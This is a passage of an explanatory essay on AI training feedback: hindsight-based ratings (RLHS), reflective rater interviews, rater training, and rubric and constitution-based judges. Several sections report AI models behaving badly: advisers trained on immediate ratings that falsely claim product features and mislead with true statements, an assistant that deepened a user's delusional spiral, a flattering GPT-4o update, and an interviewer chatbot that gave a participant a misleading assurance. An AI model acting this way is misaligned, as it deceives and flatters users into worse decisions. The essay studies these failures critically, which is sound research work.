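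This protects the method even when the world model makes mistakes, because the adviser can't cause them through what it says. But the adviser could still learn to exploit them. If the world model wrongly treated every television from one brand as reliable, an adviser that steered shoppers towards that brand would earn better ratings. Developers therefore need to check whether the simulation favours particular choices.

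### Measuring what the shopper gained

To test the method, Liang and colleagues built an online marketplace in which an adviser knew the features of three products and the shopper had to ask about them. They scored each decision by its true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product costs $400 scores 400/500 = 0.8.

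During training, Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper, simulated the outcomes and judged the advisers. Each kind of task used 10,000 training comparisons. The advisers were much smaller models, Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B.

After reinforcement learning on immediate ratings, the Llama-2 adviser's average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71. Since no decision scores below −1, at least 71% of the simulated shoppers must have bought something unsuitable. After training on hindsight ratings, the average rating was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18.

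Using the small adviser model itself to simulate outcomes gave a true utility of 0.12, so the method did not depend on a large world model. In simulated tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice, immediate ratings again lowered true utility and hindsight ratings raised it. In the marketplace, however, predicting an outcome mostly meant looking up whether a product had a feature, which is much easier than predicting what will happen to someone who quits a job to open a café.

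### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two advisers on 200 people recruited online. Both were trained from Llama-3-8B, one on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. Each participant used one adviser in one of ten shopping situations, with ten people per adviser in each situation.

Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about the feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the adviser right after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the adviser again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers used returns to measure regret.

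| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two advisers' immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who had only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second. Yet the second adviser's users made much better purchases and were much less likely to regret them. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between users' initial satisfaction and the quality of their decisions for the first adviser, but they found a clear one for the second, so the second adviser's immediate ratings were more informative.

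This is good evidence that people can be equally pleased with honest and misleading advice until they see the result. It is weaker evidence about training on people's hindsight ratings, because a language model supplied all the training labels and the participants only tested the finished advisers.

Liang and colleagues compared that language model with people in a separate study. For ten situations from the training set, 30 participants each chose between two stores' advisers after talking to both. The language model matched the majority's choice in all ten situations, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But with only ten situations, a model that matched the majority 74% of the time would still match all ten about once in 20 attempts. Liang and colleagues also don't mention showing participants any outcomes, so the study supports using the model for immediate choices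 more than for hindsight ones.

The main study was artificial in other ways. Participants were buying products to meet someone else's requirement and weren't spending their own money, so a bad purchase cost them nothing. The advisers' replies were written in advance, so participants couldn't question an adviser about a suspicious claim. The 200 participants judged replies from only ten situations, so the very small p-values, down to 4 × 10⁻⁹, probably overstate how reliably the results would carry over to new situations.

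Most importantly, everyone could agree on what counted as a good outcome. The product either had the required feature or it didn't, and the buyer found out at once.

### False claims and omissions

In *Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up by much of the same team, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how immediate ratings had changed the advisers by varying what an adviser knew about the cheapest product's most important feature. When the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed the feature was present 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the adviser had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

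The researchers estimated the adviser's beliefs about the products from the probabilities it gave to different answers in a multiple-choice test. After training, its claims moved away from these beliefs, which suggests that it often still had the right information but didn't report it.

They also measured *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. An adviser might, for example, mention an investment fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risk. Before training, paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the user's utility, after accounting for three other kinds of misleading language. After training on immediate ratings, the drop was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for unverified claims.

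A fact-checker who examines each sentence separately can miss paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. A bad outcome can reveal the deception even if no one identifies the misleading sentence. Hindsight therefore has an advantage over showing raters a list of factual errors, though the follow-up did not test hindsight ratings.

Hindsight ratings have a similar weakness when the user never learns what the adviser left out. In a failure case from *RLHS*, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The adviser, trained on hindsight ratings, recommended a $950 model and said it was the only one with adjustable racks, but a $770 model had them too. The shopper would receive a suitable dishwasher and have no obvious reason to complain, although the purchase scored only 0.81 (770/950).

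This happened because the simulated shopper learned only about the product she had bought, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. Oracle hindsight, which reveals everything about the available products, brought ratings and true utility closer together. A developer can reveal everything about three dishwashers, but usually not about all the careers or medical treatments that an adviser failed to mention.

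No later study seems to have trained an adviser on hindsight ratings from people, or tested one on decisions with real consequences for them.

### Harms that hindsight misses

Hindsight ratings can miss rare harms if each rater sees only one outcome, because the verdict depends partly on luck, as Ruth's did. If one changing mole in 50 is dangerous, 49 raters in 50 would see a simulated future in which the mole was harmless, and hindsight would strengthen the preference for reassurance.

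A simulation can avoid this problem better than real experience can, because the developer could show each rater 50 possible outcomes, including the dangerous one, or what would have happened had the user followed the other advice. This only helps if the simulated risks are accurate.

Slow harms are harder to include because someone has to decide when to stop the simulation. Liang and colleagues calculate how much a rating can miss by ending too early. In their model, each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. If the simulation covers steps 0 to N, the value it leaves out can change a comparison by at most

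γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

This is a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference over an unlimited future. If γ is 0.9, simulating 22 steps brings the fraction below a tenth. If γ is 0.99, so that the distant future matters more, it takes 230 steps. Simulating a purchase may take only a few steps, but simulating a friendship with a chatbot could take thousands, which would give small errors more time to accumulate.

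In such a case there may also be no single decision to simulate. Anderson and colleagues describe a widely reported case in which a late-night conversation with an assistant grew into an all-consuming story. Over several days, the assistant kept giving the user a sense of progress and urgency while the user's sleep, eating and grip on reality got worse. A rater shown what happened after any one reply might find nothing wrong with that reply, because the damage came from the conversation as a whole. The rater would need to see all of those days in sequence, and the developer would still have to decide which replies to penalise.

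Even a perfect simulation may not settle which answer was better when people disagree about which outcome is better and there is no required feature to check, as there was in the shopping study. Raters who see that the elderly father is safer in a care home but misses his family can still disagree about the advice. The choice of what to simulate can also influence them, since a scene in which he falls at home favors the advice to move him, while a scene of a lonely Christmas in the care home favors the advice to keep him at home.

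Hindsight also doesn't prevent manufactured approval. If an assistant persuades a woman to drop her old friends and she comes to be glad she did, an accurate simulation will show that she is glad, and the assistant will score well.

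## Asking people to reflect before they judge

Showing raters errors and outcomes gives them facts, but some poor ratings come from people who already had the facts and answered before working out what they cared about. A rater comparing two replies to a grieving man may pick the warmer one in ten seconds. If someone asks her why, she may notice that only the other reply answered his question about the funeral. Researchers have tried to prompt this kind of reflection by interviewing people, asking them to compare values, or teaching them a way of judging.

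Studies of these methods can measure three different results:

- *Prediction*: whether a model built from a person's considered answers predicts her later choices.
- *Approval*: whether she thinks the process represented her well.
- *Behaviour*: whether a policy trained on the result acts better.

An interview that does well on one measure may not do well on another. For example, someone can approve of an interview that recorded her views wrongly, and a model can predict her choices well because the interview changed them.

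### Interviewing people about their reasons

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a system that interviews a person and then judges an agent's behaviour by what she said. In their first study, participants watched an agent collect apples on a small grid, where it and three neighbours each owned an orchard, and said whether it behaved respectfully. The interview had four steps:

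1. The system sorted more than 1,000 recorded episodes into groups and showed a typical one from each. The participant said in one to three sentences whether the agent was respectful, and why.
2. A language model guessed what she was basing her answers on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. It also suggested other considerations, such as whether the agent picked up litter. She replied, and could explain the episodes again if her view had changed.
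3. The system picked the episode it was least sure how to classify and asked her about it. It measured uncertainty as 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities it gave to the labels "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02.
4. A language model received the whole conversation along with a new episode and labelled the agent's behaviour.

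Blair, Larson and Law (2025) report the same results in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* and call the last step a verbal reward model. This model needs no training because the prompt includes the person's own words.

Twenty-one people took part in the orchard study, and nine others did the same with dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. All 30 came from the University of Waterloo. After the interview, each person labelled 50 more cases. The researchers tested the models on 20 of these and trained small neural networks on the other 30. For each person, they also built a verbal reward model without the reflective exchange.

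| Correct on the test cases | Orchard | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal reward model, with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Verbal reward model, without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Each orchard figure is the average of the accuracy on respectful cases and the accuracy on disrespectful cases, so guessing would give 50%. Reflection added 9 percentage points in the orchard cases (95% interval 5 to 13) and 12 in the car dilemmas (95% interval 4 to 27).

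In the car dilemmas, plain labels did better than the interview and took less time. The interview averaged about 18 minutes, while people labelled 50 cases in about 12 minutes. At that rate, 30 labels took roughly 7 minutes. In the orchard study, 30 labels also took less time, about 8 minutes compared with 16 for the interview, but the interview predicted people better.

The two tasks differ in ways that may explain this. People agreed more with one another about the cars, and the network received each dilemma as a ready-made list of 26 numbers. In the orchard, participants used 12 criteria, and only two used the same set. Some criteria depended on the order of events, such as whether the agent cleared litter before eating apples. A person can state such a rule in one sentence, but a network may need many examples to learn it. The interviewer ran on GPT-3.5, according to the 2025 paper, and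 a current model might get more out of the same conversation.

The 2024 and 2025 papers describe the unreflective model differently. According to the 2024 paper, that model used only what people wrote before the reflective exchange, so it would also have lacked their explanation of the uncertain episode. The 2025 paper describes the model's examples as including uncertain ones. If the 2024 account is right, some of the improvement over the unreflective model may come from an extra example.

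More seriously, people labelled the test cases after the interview, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Only the reflective model had those suggestions and people's replies in its prompt. The reflective model may have predicted better partly because the interview had moved people towards criteria already in its prompt. No group labelled the cases without an interview first.

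The studies measured prediction over an interval of minutes. Blair and colleagues did not train an agent on the rewards, though they cite earlier work in which agents performed about as well as the reward models used to train them.

### Asking which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used an interview to collect values that a single shared model could follow. They recruited a sample of 500 Americans that matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. The process took a median of 15 minutes.

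Each participant chose one of three questions a chatbot might receive, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion or a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework. A GPT-4 interviewer asked what the participant would pay attention to when answering. If someone gave a slogan, it asked for a personal story or asked about a person they admired.

It then wrote a *values card*, which has a title and a short list of things to attend to. The list should include only considerations that matter in themselves. For someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, it could include an intimate setting but not whether the restaurant is open. The interview produced a card for 97% of participants, and the system merged cards that expressed the same value.

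Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three of these stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. In this method, a new value is wiser than an old one if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one. This can happen because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it against other concerns.

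For example, participants agreed that a parent who moved from instilling discipline to encouraging curiosity had become wiser, because both aim to give the child a sense of achievement. They didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because those are different goods.

When a majority agreed about a move from one value to another, the system added an arrow between them. The finished *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then the support for A over B also counts towards D.

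Ranking values by PageRank can raise a value that gets few direct votes. "Informed Autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had had or considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method finds expertise without anyone naming experts beforehand, but this is weak evidence because it covers only one value on one question.

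The main results measure approval. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. Participants also rated the process higher than two groups of 300 people rated Pol.is, a website where users vote on one another's short statements. As the main text describes it, the question about the value's position was only about fairness. An appendix presents the resulting 89% as the share who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, but people can think an outcome is fair and still prefer their own value.

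People also tend to approve of careful thought in itself. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, participants rated deliberate reasoning above intuitive reasoning even when the descriptions gave both the same accuracy score. So people may rate a 15-minute conversation about their values highly regardless of what ends up in the graph.

Participants also saw values from their own question mixed with values from the other two, and picked out those that would be wise to apply. They chose 38.2% of the values from their own question and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations. But the cards may be too general to give a model much guidance if one written about the weapons of the January 6 rioters suits a question about homework equally well.

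To train a model on this graph, the researchers suggest finding the top-ranked value for each point in a conversation, then having people or a language model rate answers by how well they follow that value. No one trained such a model, and the researchers demonstrated only a prompted GPT-4 that looked up values during a conversation.

### Teaching raters how to judge

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, tests whether researchers can change how people turn their values into choices. People in the study compared short clips of a vehicle driving around a grid.

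Suppose the vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. It starts five moves from the goal, so its best possible total is 45. In one clip it makes three moves towards the goal, and in the other it makes three moves away and collects two coins.

| | Points in the clip | Best total still to come | Overall | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −3 | 48 | 45 | 0 |
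| Away, with two coins | −1 | 42 | 41 | 4 |

A rater who judges by *partial return*, the points earned within the clip, prefers the second clip. A rater who judges by *regret* prefers the first. Regret here means how far the decisions fall short of the best available ones, not a feeling. It is the sum over the steps of

V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

where V*(s) is the best total the vehicle can expect from its position s, and Q*(s, a) is the best it can expect once it has made move a from there.

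The two rules also treat luck differently. A winning lottery ticket has a high return, but buying it was still a poor decision. In the case of Ruth's café, a rater using regret would judge whether the advice was the best available given the odds, regardless of how the café turned out. A training method that assumes one rule will infer the wrong preferences from raters who use the other.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all participants the scoring system, then tried several ways to shift their choices towards one rule or the other. Each experiment had a comparison group that they did not try to influence.

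| What the researchers did | People per group | Choices moved towards partial return? | Choices moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's value under the rule | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the rule beforehand | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the rule, then switched to a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

Developers don't know the true reward, so they can't display the values, and only the other methods are practical. In the new game, people who had learned to calculate regret reported more difficulty concentrating. The untrained group already judged largely by the quality of the decisions, which left less room for improvement.

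Raters answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" In another version of the game, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, one new wording did not move people significantly towards the intended rule but did move them towards a different one. A developer should therefore test a new question on raters before using it to collect data.

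The researchers also fitted reward functions to samples of each group's choices, found the best policy under each, and counted how often those policies came close to the best possible score. Training and rewording mostly helped. One exception was the group that learned partial return and stayed in the same game. Their choices followed the rule closely, but the resulting policies did worse than those from untrained raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recovering rewards under that rule, but they overlook the exception when they conclude that all the training-based methods produced better-aligned rewards.

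Participants also judged only the behaviour of a vehicle in a simple game. They had learned what every coin and move was worth, so they didn't have to work out their own values, as someone judging advice about an ageing father would. The rules differ only when people judge a sequence of decisions. Most preference tuning of chatbots treats an answer as a single decision, so this kind of training would matter more for long conversations and for agents that carry out tasks.

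### When thinking makes a judgement worse

Research on introspection gives some reason to doubt that reflection improves judgement. In 1991 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had people rate jams. According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching video about the experiment, people who simply rated the jams came close to experts' ratings, while people who thought about the reasons for their ratings agreed with the experts much less.

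The proposed explanation is that people who look for reasons settle on noticeable but irrelevant details. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who present the experiment, give the example of someone who reads restaurant reviews because a friend will want the choice explained, and then picks a worse restaurant. A rater who has to justify her choice between two chatbot answers might likewise mention headings and statistics because they are easier to describe than a tactless tone. Asking for reasons could then increase the reward for trivial features.

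*Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* recounts a 1993 study by Wilson and others in which people chose a poster to hang at home. Those told to deliberate were less satisfied with their poster a few weeks later. This bears more directly on preference data than the jam result does. Someone who likes a jam that experts dislike hasn't necessarily made a mistake, but the poster study measured people's own later satisfaction with their choices.

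*Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* also suggests when to expect such harm. A poster is only meant to please its owner, so an immediate feeling is a good basis for choosing one, and deliberation makes people rely less on that feeling. By the same reasoning, reflection could worsen ratings of jokes, poems or the tone of a condolence message. It should do less harm where first impressions are unreliable, as with the reassuring answer about a changing mole.

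Telling people to deliberate sometimes makes no difference. *Time Is Money* randomly assigned 58 people to decide intuitively and 42 to deliberate. Both groups averaged 0.54 on a questionnaire about common decision biases, where 1 means every choice was rational. Thinking longer may not help people who don't know which rule applies.

Neither the jam study nor the poster study seems to have had a large preregistered replication, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Neither study involved AI answers. Still, they give developers reason to check whether reflection improves ratings on each kind of prompt, instead of assuming that it does.

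### How an interviewer can steer the answer

A language model that asks people questions can also attribute views to them that they didn't express. Klingefjord and colleagues publish a conversation with a participant who wrote that the girl in the abortion question should not have an abortion, because it would be murder. The chatbot asked about the participant's own faith, then wrote a card in which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

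She accepted the card only for Christians, because she could not encourage people to follow religions she considered false. The chatbot assured her that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users and asked whether she was satisfied, and she said no. When it asked again, this time only about its conversations with her, she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

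The card shown in the transcript doesn't contain the participant's condition. The assurance was also misleading, since the cards were meant to guide a model that many people would use. Klingefjord and colleagues present the conversation as a success because it moved from an ideological statement to a personal value. But her view about what the girl should do was lost. A developer may have good reasons to keep that view out of a shared model, but should not describe its removal as the conclusion she reached on reflection.

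The stories about growing wiser carry a similar risk. GPT-4 wrote them to make each move look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by writing stories in both directions and showing each to a different group. If most of one group say that a parent became wiser by moving from discipline to curiosity, and most of the other group say the same about the opposite move, the votes mainly reflect how well the stories were written.

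For interviews, a developer could randomly assign raters to four groups before they judge the same pairs:

| Before judging, the group has | What the group reveals |
|---|---|
| An unrelated task of the same length | How people judge without an interview |
| An interview that asks for reasons and examples but suggests nothing | The effect of reflection |
| The same interview, plus suggestions that favour frankness | The effect of suggestions, compared with the group below |
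| The same interview, plus suggestions that favour comfort | The effect of suggestions, compared with the group above |

If raters choose the franker answer 62% of the time after suggestions about frankness and 48% after suggestions about comfort, the interviewer's choice of suggestions caused the 14-point difference. If each rater judges 20 pairs and the share of frank choices has a standard deviation of 20 points across raters, the test would detect a true difference of 8 points about 80% of the time with 100 raters per group.

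All four groups should hear the same explanation of how the developer will use their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their judgements when they believed they were training an AI system.

A developer can also check a verbal reward model by having people label some cases before the interview and similar cases afterwards. If the model predicts the later labels much better than the earlier ones, it has probably learned views that the interview helped to create.

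### A trial with three labels

To find out whether reflection is worth paying for, a team could ask the same person to label the same pair of responses three times, first quickly, then after an interview, and again a week later.

Suppose 200 raters each judge 20 pairs of answers to requests for advice, taking about a minute per pair. Half then have a 15-minute interview in which the interviewer suggests nothing, and the other half do an unrelated task for 15 minutes. Everyone judges the pairs again, in a new order and with the two answers swapped at random. A week later, they all judge the pairs a third time, without an interview.

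Paying all 200 raters $20 an hour for 75 minutes each costs $5,000. A recruitment platform that charges a third on top would bring this to about $6,700. Klingefjord and colleagues used about 35,000 tokens per participant, so 100 interviews of that length would need 3.5 million tokens, which should cost less than $100 at typical prices. The team should also recruit some extra people, because not everyone will return after a week.

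The results might look like this:

| Share of labels | Interview | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|
| Changed between the quick label and the second one | 24% | 12% |
| Changed, and stayed changed a week later | 18% | 7% |
| Differed between the quick label and the one a week later | 26% | 18% |

In this example, half of the changes after the interview would have happened anyway, but the interview produced an extra 11 lasting changes per 100 labels. If those changes had disappeared within the week, they would have reflected only another passing mood.

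The team also needs to know which way the labels change. Suppose raters first choose the reassuring answer 60% of the time, which gives a fitted reward gap of 0.41 in its favour. If 20 labels in 100 switch away from that answer and 4 switch to it, its share falls to 44% and the gap becomes −0.24, so the reward model scores the other answer higher. If 12 switch each way, 24 labels still change, but the share stays at 60% and the gap at 0.41.

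Reflection can make raters' judgments worse, even when the change lasts. The team could therefore include some pairs where experts agree on the better answer, such as answers about a changing mole, and others that differ only in tone. If reflection makes raters agree more with the experts on health questions but only makes their choices about tone less stable, the team should pay for reflective labels on health questions and keep quick ones for tone.

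Reflective labels needn't be very expensive if one interview covers many pairs. In this example, a quick label costs about 33 cents. Adding a 15-minute interview raises the cost per label to 58 cents if the interview covers 20 pairs, or $1.33 if it covers only five.

So far, the trial has measured only how stable people's judgements are. To test whether reflective labels would make a policy behave better, the team could fine-tune two copies of a reward model, one on the interview group's quick labels and one on their reflective labels. Each copy would then pick the best of 16 answers to each new prompt, and new judges would compare the picks. The judges would need the relevant facts and time to think before choosing, because quick judgements would tend to favour the copy trained on quick labels.

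## Replacing quick ratings with written principles and LLM judges

An interview can improve the labels of only one rater at a time. A developer can instead write principles for what a good answer should do and have an LLM judge apply them to every answer. The people writing them can spend weeks on a sentence, consult doctors and argue with one another, which a rater can't do while choosing between two answers. The judge's ratings depend on what the principles say and how the judge interprets them.

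### From a constitution to a rubric

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an influential version of this idea in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and used it in two stages:

1. A model that was already helpful answered requests designed to draw out harmful answers. It then criticised each answer in the light of one of the principles and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.
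2. The fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers to such requests, and a language model chose the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

People still supplied the choices about helpfulness, so the principles replaced human ratings only for harmlessness.

Recent work often uses rubrics that are specific to a prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for judging answers to a given prompt, and warns that ambiguous wording affects training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model turn a reference answer into a checklist, labelling each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of their method, the judge marks each item as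 met or not, and the reward is

(sum of the weights of the items met) / (sum of all the weights)

One of the paper's questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The reference answer gives 780 milliequivalents as the full correction but only about 150 as the recommended dose, for safety. The paper's rubric has two essential items (the right formula and the safe dose) weighted 1.0 each, three important items weighted 0.7 each, one optional item weighted 0.3 and one pitfall weighted 0.9, for a total weight of 5.3.

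Suppose one answer applies the formula, uses the patient's data and recommends the full 780. It meets one essential and one important item, so it earns 1.7/5.3 = 0.32. Another answer uses the patient's data and recommends 150, but leaves out the formula and any explanation. It also earns 0.32, although only the first answer could harm the patient.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) argues against adding up points, partly because different patterns of passes and failures can earn the same reward. It uses a model from educational testing that estimates an answer's quality from the whole pattern and gives more weight to items that better separate good answers from bad ones. Across several tests, this method scored 1.7 points higher than the paper's standard training method. But the items that best separate answers aren't necessarily the ones that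 matter most to the patient, so a developer might still want to give no reward to any answer with an unsafe dose.

The bicarbonate rubric also has an item that could reward a mistake. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that meeting one earns points, but this item reads as a description of the mistake: the answer "does not mention the risks" of overcorrection. A judge that took it literally would award 0.9 for leaving the risks out, and the dangerous answer would earn 0.49. A developer should check whether each item describes good behavior or a mistake before training on it.

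### How much the rubric added

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. In the runs below, the judge, GPT-4o mini, gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10, and in the rubric runs it was given the whole rubric. They tested the trained models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

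| What the judge had besides the prompt and the answer | Policy's test score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric raised the score by 12 points over a judge with no guidance. Showing the judge a reference answer instead of a rubric raised it by 7.8 points. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed the reference answer, but the difference was only 0.3 points.

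GPT-4o mini also graded the trained policies, so a policy could have scored higher by learning that model's quirks. Those quirks are a harder way to explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers, where the rubrics raised accuracy by up to 7% relative to a judge without a rubric.

Rubrics written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct. Such rubrics are harder to write for personal advice, because nobody has a reference answer for a question like whether to open a café, whereas a doctor can supply one for a question about bicarbonate.

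### What the laboratories say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic released its current constitution in January 2026 and, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), uses it directly in training, including to produce synthetic data and rank responses.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* uses reflection as its test for reliance: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. Claude should avoid "being sycophantic or trying to foster excessive engagement or reliance on itself" where this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Anthropic compares the right kind of engagement to a good friendship, which people return to because it adds to their lives, not out of compulsion.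 To infer what a person would endorse, Claude has to use clues such as a stated wish to improve their skills.

OpenAI calls its written principles the Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to optimise "for user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". This rules out pursuing engagement for its own sake but doesn't make what users think on reflection the test of benefit.

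Publishing principles doesn't show that training achieves them. In early 2025, The Decoder reported that a new version of OpenAI's Model Spec called for a "firm sounding board" in place of "a sponge that doles out praise". That April, OpenAI released a flattering GPT-4o update that it then had to withdraw. Anthropic says that its constitution "directly shapes" Claude's behaviour, but that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to it.

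In OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested, on 87%.

Some of the improvement is expected, because the Model Spec changed after OpenAI trained the older models. The model that did the grading also got the highest score, and it may interpret the spec in much the same way when grading as when answering. The test has fewer than three simple prompts per clause and no separate score for sycophancy, so it provides little evidence about flattery. It also measures whether answers fit the Model Spec, and a user might still reject some answers that do on reflection.

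An outside comparison is more direct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta gave 14 released models prompts designed to invite undue agreement. Without any information about the user, the models agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%, with Claude models near the low end. The comparison shows that low rates are possible, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any document, because Anthropic's models differ from the others in far more than their constitution.

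### Rubrics that reward agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether well-meant rubrics can make a model more sycophantic. They started from 3,602 labels for values that researchers had found in real conversations with AI and searched for the ones most likely to cause trouble.

Claude 4 Sonnet rated how likely each value was to produce sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. For 200 of the riskier and more common values, it then predicted whether a judge who strongly prioritised the value would prefer a sycophantic answer or an appropriate one in each of 20 scenarios. For 70% of these values, it predicted that the judge would prefer the sycophantic answer at least 80% of the time. These rates are probably too high, because the prompt stated that one answer was more sycophantic and described how the value could lead to sycophancy.

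The researchers chose 20 values from the top of this list, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each without being asked for anything sycophantic. Under its supportiveness rubric, the best answers "validate" the user's views and avoid expressing doubt. Its social harmony rubric favours answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also got a second rubric that prioritised its opposite, such as honest, critical assessment instead of supportiveness.

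The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each of the 40 rubrics, plus one on a neutral rubric. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored every answer from 1 to 5. After 1,000 training steps, the researchers tested all the copies with a different judge prompt.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Stressed the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Suppressed the value | 36.93% |

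Stressing a value rather than suppressing it raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points on average and by 5.98 for supportiveness. Compared with the neutral rubric, stressing the value added only 2 points. But in all 20 pairs, the model trained to prioritise the value agreed inappropriately more often. If the rubrics made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in a million times. The average gap was still growing, from 1.07 points at step 250 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at the end.

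When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, stressing self-expression increased inappropriate agreement, while stressing realistic expectations or clinical precision reduced it. This is unsurprising given how the rubrics are worded. The one for realistic expectations, for example, penalises answers that don't correct unrealistic assumptions.

The main experiment shows that a rubric can teach sycophancy without mentioning it, but not how often developers' rubrics do so, because the researchers selected the 20 values adversarially. The random values are a better guide to that, and they suggest no general push towards agreement. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the researchers used only one small model. A larger model trained for longer might learn more sycophancy from the rubric, or it might already have firmer habits of correcting people. Bhattacharjee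 and colleagues claim only to have found a plausible mechanism.

### Rewording "be supportive"

Suppose a user, Marek, plans to borrow $20,000 to sell candles online for $12 each. Materials and postage come to $14 per candle, and he expects to make up the difference by selling more. The policy writes three answers:

- The first praises his ambition and suggests a name for the shop.
- The second says that the candles sound appealing, but that he'll lose $2 on every one, so he should test a higher price before borrowing.
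- The third tells him that the plan is hopeless and gives no reason.

If a developer writes "be supportive" in the rubric and the judge interprets it much as Claude Opus did, as an instruction to affirm the user and avoid doubt, it might score the answers 5, 2 and 1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues converted such scores to rewards with the formula (score − 1)/4, which gives 1, 0.25 and 0. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of each answer.

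The developer could reword the line like this:

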